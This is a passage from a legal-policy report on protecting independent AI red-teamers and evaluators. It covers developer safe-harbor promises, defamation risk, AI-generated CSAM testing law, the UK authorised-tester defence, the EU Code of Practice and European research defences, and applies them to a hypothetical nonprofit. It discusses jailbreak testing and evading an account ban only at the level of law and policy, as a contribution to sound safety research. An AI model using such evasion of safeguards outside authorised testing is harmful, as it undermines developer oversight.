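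The developer's promise binds only the developer. If an evaluator tests a shop's customer service bot that runs on OpenAI's model, OpenAI's safe harbor would not stop the shop from suing. It also would not stop a lawsuit from a film studio that objected to images an evaluator had generated. In either case, the developer would only have to make known that the research was in good faith, and would not have to pay the evaluator's lawyers. The letter's word "indemnify" implied more protection than the model wording provides. *Position*, the version of the paper for a machine-learning conference, uses the more accurate word "protecting".

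### Defamation and trade libel

The model wording does not mention what a researcher may say about the developer. Read literally, "any legal action" would include a defamation suit over the report. An evaluator could also argue that actual malice, which a famous developer would have to prove, is the opposite of good faith, so the developer would be giving up only suits it could not have won.

A developer would reply that the promise concerns research, and that the specific commitments below it all deal with access, copyright locks and terms of service. A court could easily agree, since companies rarely give up the right to sue over false accusations unless they do so explicitly. HackerOne's promise not to take legal action is ambiguous in the same way. A developer that wanted to reassure evaluators could add a promise not to sue over published results unless it has evidence that the author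 knew they were false.

The promise probably doesn't cover a subpoena either, since a subpoena is not a claim against the researcher.

### Bad actors and the cost of review

Facebook's 2018 objection applies more strongly to AI companies, because a malicious person can do more harm with a nerve agent recipe than with a scraped profile.

Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what people did, judged afterwards. Someone who gets the recipe and tells nobody has not reported the flaw, so the developer can still sue them or call the police. This is a convincing answer about lawsuits. A developer's policy on civil claims doesn't determine whether a terrorist types a prompt, and under the safe harbor the developer keeps everything it would need to act against one.

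The reply works less well for account suspensions. A developer has to decide whether to block an account while the person is still using it, and the person may get harmful instructions before anyone reviews the case. The technical safe harbor therefore needs advance registration, and developers can reasonably treat a registered university group differently from an anonymous customer. They could also leave the strongest safeguards on for everyone and promise only to restore researchers' accounts later. This would delay researchers somewhat without helping real attackers.

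Reviewing appeals would probably cost a large developer relatively little. Suppose a company suspends 10,000 accounts a month and 5% of the owners say they were doing research. If each of those 500 appeals takes half an hour, the company needs 250 hours a month, or fewer than two full-time staff. Harder cases would take longer, and false claims would multiply if people learned that the excuse worked. Registration would limit false claims, because staff could reject an appeal from anyone who hadn't registered. The burden would be more serious for a start-up with ten employees.

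Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that their proposal needed a fuller answer to its critics and more evidence about the trade-offs. A developer could provide some of that evidence by running the scheme for a year and publishing how many registered researchers misused it.

A more basic weakness of a voluntary scheme is that the developers with the most to hide have the least reason to join. Blili-Hamelin, Anderson and colleagues argue in *ARVA Announces Support for Open Letter on Voluntary Safe Harbor Protections* that voluntary programmes could still lead to deeper change, because companies that receive reports learn how to fix what outsiders find. OpenAI's move from excluding all safety reports in 2023 to paying for some of them in 2026 gives that argument some support, though the change took three years and the public programme still excludes jailbreaks.

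### The nonprofit under the model wording

If the developer in the example report had adopted the 2024 wording in full, the safe harbor would cover the nonprofit's 1,000 forbidden requests, but the nonprofit would also have to follow the disclosure rules. If it reported its findings to the developer on June 1 and the agreed waiting period was 90 days, it could publish the details from August 30. If it published on June 1 without warning, it would probably lose the whole safe harbor, and the developer could bring every claim it has now.

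If the nonprofit did wait, its position would look like this.

| Developer's response | Effect of the model wording |
|---|---|
| Breach of contract, including $8,000 of staff time | The developer has waived the terms it would sue over |
| CFAA claim over the first account | The access was authorized |
| CFAA claim over the second account | Uncertain |
| Section 1201 claim | The developer has promised not to bring it |
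| Closing the first account | The nonprofit can appeal and should get the account back |
| Defamation or trade libel over "false" | Probably still possible |
| Subpoena in somebody else's lawsuit | Still possible |

It is unclear whether the safe harbor covers the second account. The developer had authorized the research and offered an appeal, so the nonprofit could have appealed and waited about 30 days for a decision. By opening another account instead, it ignored the procedure that the safe harbor depends on. It could argue that the general authorization still applied, since the wording protects research rather than particular accounts. That argument would fail if the developer had clearly told the nonprofit that the authorization was over.

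The developer could still sue over the sentence "the developer's safety figure is false" and ask for the profit it lost on the $20 million contract. The waiting period gives the developer 90 days to explain its own test before the report appears. The nonprofit could weaken the developer's claim by using that explanation to correct the sentence, but publishing the sentence unchanged would help the developer prove actual malice.

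## Protection set by law: statutes, regulators and outputs that are illegal to produce

A developer's promise not to sue can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges or another company from suing, and it can't make an illegal output legal to produce. Only legislation can do those things, and legislators wrote very little of the current law with AI evaluators in mind.

### Outputs that are illegal to produce

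Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) made with AI is the clearest example of an output that is illegal to produce. An evaluator who gets an image generator to produce it may have committed a serious crime, and wanting to make the model safer is not a defence. By contrast, getting a chatbot to describe how to make a poison usually breaches only a contract.

In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on child pornography made without real children. Congress responded with a new federal statute, Section 1466A. According to Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?*, that statute survives because it covers only material that is also legally obscene. Stricter laws apply to images of identifiable real children. In *United States v. Anderegg* (2025), a federal judge in Wisconsin let prosecutors charge a man with using the image generator Stable Diffusion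 to produce obscene images of fictional children, but dismissed a charge of possessing them at home. The dismissal doesn't help evaluators, who have to produce an image to find out whether a model will. Material with serious scientific value isn't obscene, but an evaluator who relied on that would have to argue it as a defendant in a criminal trial.

Federal law has a narrow defence for someone who possesses fewer than three such images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, without showing them to anyone else. It might protect an evaluator who comes across one by accident. It doesn't apply to a charge of production, and it is no help to an evaluator measuring how often a model fails.

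Federal law doesn't protect companies or researchers who test whether AI models can generate child sexual abuse material, as Mithani (2025) explains in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Arkansas's statute has an exception for adversarial testing, but a state can't exempt anyone from federal law. Staff at Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child protection software, have to wait for feedback from partners authorized to handle the images, and they avoid some research because they can't tell which parts are legal.

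Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbor. She told Mithani that the Justice Department could also publish a letter promising not to prosecute testers, as it did for security researchers in 2022, or the president could issue an executive order, but a later administration could withdraw either. To keep offenders from posing as testers, Congress could limit immunity to a company's employees and contractors. That limit is sensible for material that is illegal to produce, but it would leave uninvited evaluators unprotected.

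In *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), OpenAI also asks for a safe harbor. It wants states to protect good-faith "safety research and red-teaming", and federal policymakers to create clear protections for testing with images. It describes those who need protection as "providers", meaning companies like itself. It also asks states to make clear that deliberately trying to produce CSAM with a prompt is a crime even when the model refuses. The safe harbor and the criminal provision are each reasonable separately, but if a state adopted both and protected only providers, an outside evaluator could be guilty of an attempt for confirming that a safeguard worked.

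### Britain's authorised testers

Britain's legal protection goes further than that of the United States, but it cannot be used yet. Creating, possessing or distributing AI-generated CSAM is already a crime in Britain, according to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). In its *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* (November 2025), the government acknowledged that this law blocked companies from testing their models, or made testing very risky, so developers couldn't check whether their safeguards worked.

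Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets a minister create a defence for people the government has authorised to test technology. The defence can cover CSAM, extreme pornography and sexual images of adults made or shared without their consent. The minister can charge fees, withdraw an authorisation, attach conditions to it, and make breaking those conditions an offence punishable by a fine. The power took effect on June 29, 2026, but the defence won't exist until the minister makes regulations and both Houses of Parliament approve them. The minister appears to have made none by early December, so testers are still in the same legal position as before the Act.

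In its press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the government says it expects to authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes abuse images. Section 111 doesn't exclude universities or independent nonprofits, but the minister decides whom to authorise, and Parliament doesn't review individual authorisations.

The defence covers only the listed offences, none of which is in the Computer Misuse Act. An authorised tester that evaded a ban on its account could still face prosecution for unauthorised access, and a developer could still sue it for breach of contract. The 2026 Act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a model adapted to produce CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. That offence was not yet in force in August 2026. Once it is, a researcher who downloads such a model to study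 it will need authorisation.

An unauthorised evaluator in either country should leave this category out of its tests, and say so in its report, until a regulator or Congress offers better legal protection.

### What researchers have asked Congress for

Most forbidden outputs, such as racist jokes or bad medical advice, are legal to generate. Three of the people behind the 2024 safe harbor proposal asked Congress to protect research on these outputs. Their memo for the Federation of American Scientists, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), recommended extending the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill on social media research, to generative AI. They reported that several companies had said they would not change their policies until the government required it. If that is still true, it is the best argument for legislation over voluntary promises.

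Section 9 of the bill would protect people who collect information from social media for journalism or research against both civil claims and criminal charges. Its conditions are much like those in the Knight First Amendment Institute's draft. Adding the words "generative AI platforms" would not be enough, because a red teamer gets a model to produce something its developer has forbidden, whereas a social media researcher copies posts that already exist. Unless Congress also rewrote the list of protected methods, a developer could argue that the law covered saving an answer but not writing the prompt that produced it. The memo includes no draft wording for this part.

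It does include wording for a smaller change. Congress had told the Defense Department to set up a bug bounty, limited to security flaws, for the AI models it was adopting. Klyman and colleagues wanted the bounty to cover "unsafe model behaviors" as well. This change would have given researchers permission to test some models the military uses, but no protection anywhere else.

Stanford HAI's 2025 policy brief makes the firmer recommendation that policymakers require safe harbors if developers won't adopt them. As in the 2024 proposal, anyone who followed a developer's disclosure policy would be protected from claims under the CFAA and Section 1201, and vetted researchers would be protected from account suspension. The proposal excludes research that was already illegal, so it wouldn't protect someone testing for CSAM. The brief doesn't mention defamation or specify whether a legislature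 would bar the claims it does cover or order each company to publish a waiver. A bar would be safer for evaluators, because a company that wrote its own waiver would also set the conditions.

Recent proposals in Congress address other aspects of outside testing. In June 2026 the US House of Representatives (2026) published an amendment that would let organisations share information about AI security risks, in good faith, without breaking antitrust law. This might help an evaluator that wanted to warn several developers about the same jailbreak, but developers don't sue their critics under antitrust law. In July Senator Mark Warner introduced the Secure AI Development Act, which would set up a framework for testing advanced models before release, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Required testing would create work for contracted evaluators, but it would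 not by itself stop a developer from suing someone who tested the model after release.

### Why whistleblower laws rarely help outsiders

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, protects people who report serious dangers from advanced AI, but only if they are employees of the developer whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The report must concern a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage.

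Outside evaluators fail almost every part of the test for whistleblower protection. They don't work for the developer, they want to tell the public and not just an official, and most of their findings concern smaller harms. Whistleblower laws are meant to stop employers from firing or demoting people, so they don't fit evaluators the developer never hired.

Contracted evaluators are closer to employees, and legislators have sometimes included them in whistleblower bills. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in Congress in May 2025, would cover independent contractors.

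The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets any individual disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, without liability under trade secret law, if the sole purpose is to report a suspected violation of law. A contracted evaluator who discovers that a developer has lied to a regulator could use this protection, but it wouldn't cover giving a document that contains trade secrets to a newspaper.

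### The EU's Code of Practice

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) goes further than any of the American proposals, because it covers publication. Developers that sign it agree to give independent external evaluators free access to their most advanced models after release. They also agree not to retaliate against those evaluators for their tests or for publishing what they find, whether through legal action or technical measures, which would include closing an account.

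In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse users' confidential data, create a serious danger to public safety or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. That is about six weeks, less than half the 90 days in the 2024 proposal.

On an ordinary reading, a defamation suit over a report would be legal retaliation for publishing it. A developer might reply that the promise doesn't cover a statement like "the company lied" because it is an accusation rather than a finding.

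The protection's main weakness is that developers choose the evaluators, although they have to publish their criteria. So a student with a paid account can't claim it just by behaving well. Developers also have to arrange outside tests before release. *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that this requirement was kept despite talk of removing it. Developers can skip the tests if the model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

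By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the whole Code. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, which is the one that matters here, and Meta had refused to sign.

The Code is a voluntary way of complying with the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act. But the Act does not ban developers from suing evaluators. If a signatory sued one, the Commission could treat the broken promise as a sign that the developer was no longer following the Code, and ask it to show that it complied with the Act in some other way. That could be expensive for the developer, but the evaluator would still have to defend the lawsuit. In an American court,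 the evaluator could cite the Code as a public promise it had relied on, with the same uncertainties as any other company promise.

### Data access under the Digital Services Act

EU law gives social media researchers, but not AI evaluators, a right to data that they can enforce through a regulator. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, a researcher can ask a national authority to order a platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hand over internal data. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding, keep the data secure and publish the results free of charge. The project must concern a systemic risk, such as harm to elections or to children. For data that is already public, nonprofits can qualify without a university affiliation, and the platform must give access directly.

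The Commission enforced this in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million for several violations, including obstructing researchers' access to public data, partly through terms that banned scraping. In the United States, X had sued CCDH for breaking much the same ban.

Article 40 would help an AI evaluator only if the chatbot belonged to a service that the Commission had designated as very large. Even then, it would provide access to data but not permission to attack safeguards. The evaluator could request data on how often users had received dangerous medical advice, which an outside test can't measure, but would need other protection to test the chatbot with forbidden requests. These EU rules, which Stanford HAI describes as mandated protections for independent research, are closer to a right of access and don't bar a platform from suing.

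### Portugal and Belgium

Portugal added a research defence to its computer crime law in December 2025, effective April 3, 2026, according to Garrigues' *New legal framework for cibersecurity*. Cybersecurity Help's *Portugal updates legislation to protect ethical security research* explains that the new Article 8-A removes criminal liability for accessing a system or intercepting data without permission if the researcher's only aims are to find vulnerabilities they didn't create and to improve security by disclosing them. Researchers must report what they find promptly, do no more than is necessary, and seek no profit beyond their normal pay.

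As under the American policy on security research, a jailbreak that gets weapon instructions out of a chatbot could plausibly count as a vulnerability, but biased career advice probably could not. An evaluator who tests for bias through an ordinary account probably had lawful access and so may not need the defence. It would be most useful to someone who returned after a ban to test for a security flaw, though a prosecutor could ask why that was necessary.

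Portugal's rules on data suit statistical work even less well. Researchers must delete the data they obtained no later than 10 days after the flaw is fixed, according to ThaiCERT's *Portugal amends cybercrime law, allowing security researchers to legally test systems* (2025). If a developer patched its model on June 10, an evaluator would have to delete the test logs by June 20. If the developer then sued for defamation in September, the logs that would have proved the report true could be gone. The deletion rule is obviously right for stolen customer records, but it protects nobody when the data is a chatbot's answers to invented questions.

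Belgium has had a similar defence since 2023. Researchers there have to report to the national cybersecurity centre and need its agreement before they publish details of a flaw. This lets a government office block publication, which an evaluator might object to if the finding embarrasses the government. Germany's justice ministry proposed its own version in November 2024, and Britain is considering one.

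These defences all concern criminal law. A developer in Lisbon can still sue a researcher for breach of contract, whatever Article 8-A allows.

### Choosing testers or setting rules for everyone

A legislature can protect only approved testers, or anyone who follows certain rules. The case for requiring approval is overwhelming for CSAM, because the harm occurs when the image is created and a court can't undo it. Requiring approval to test for racist jokes would prevent little harm, because anyone with an account can already produce one, and it would exclude people like the artist Reid Southen. Weapon instructions fall between these two cases. A law could protect anyone who tests for them, on condition that they keep prompts that work and detailed answers confidential.

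Approval also gives power to whoever grants it. In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists published a proposal for an independent clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators and assign them to audits, which would at least keep developers from choosing their own evaluators. A government agency would also be independent of developers, but it might use accreditation to punish groups it disliked. The FTC's demand for Media Matters' records, which a judge found was probably retaliation, suggests this risk.

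The form of the protection matters as much as its scope. If the law offers only a defence at trial, the evaluator may have to pay for a full lawsuit to use it. Absolute immunity would avoid that expense but would also protect someone who used "research" as a cover for theft. A better rule would bar the developer's claim unless the developer shows early in the case that the evaluator broke a condition of the protection. Developers can often show this from their own logs. If the developer fails, the evaluator should recover its legal fees. Congress can write this rule into the CFAA and Section 1201, which would close the gap that state anti-SLAPP laws leave in federal court.

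Whether the protection should extend to defamation and trade libel is less clear. Constitutional law already protects honest mistakes about prominent developers, and if Congress barred all claims over published evaluations, a company harmed by a rigged test would have no remedy. A narrower rule would be enough. It would let a developer recover money lost because of a publication only by proving defamation or trade libel, not by suing for breach of contract. That would put Judge Breyer's reasoning in the CCDH case into statute, so that it applied whichever court heard the claim.

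### How these laws would treat the nonprofit

Current laws give the nonprofit in the example report almost no protection. SB 53 would cover none of its employees, and the developer never accepted it as an external evaluator under the EU Code. If any of its 1,000 requests were for CSAM, no promise from the developer could protect it from prosecution.

A federal statute modeled on Stanford HAI's brief would stop the Section 1201 claim and the CFAA claim over the first account, provided the nonprofit had followed the developer's disclosure policy. Congress would need to specify whether a banned researcher could return while an appeal is pending, or whether the statute would protect only testing done before the account closed. The second option is easier to defend because it lets developers keep criminals out, but it would also let a developer end any test it disliked unless an independent party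 reviewed the closure.
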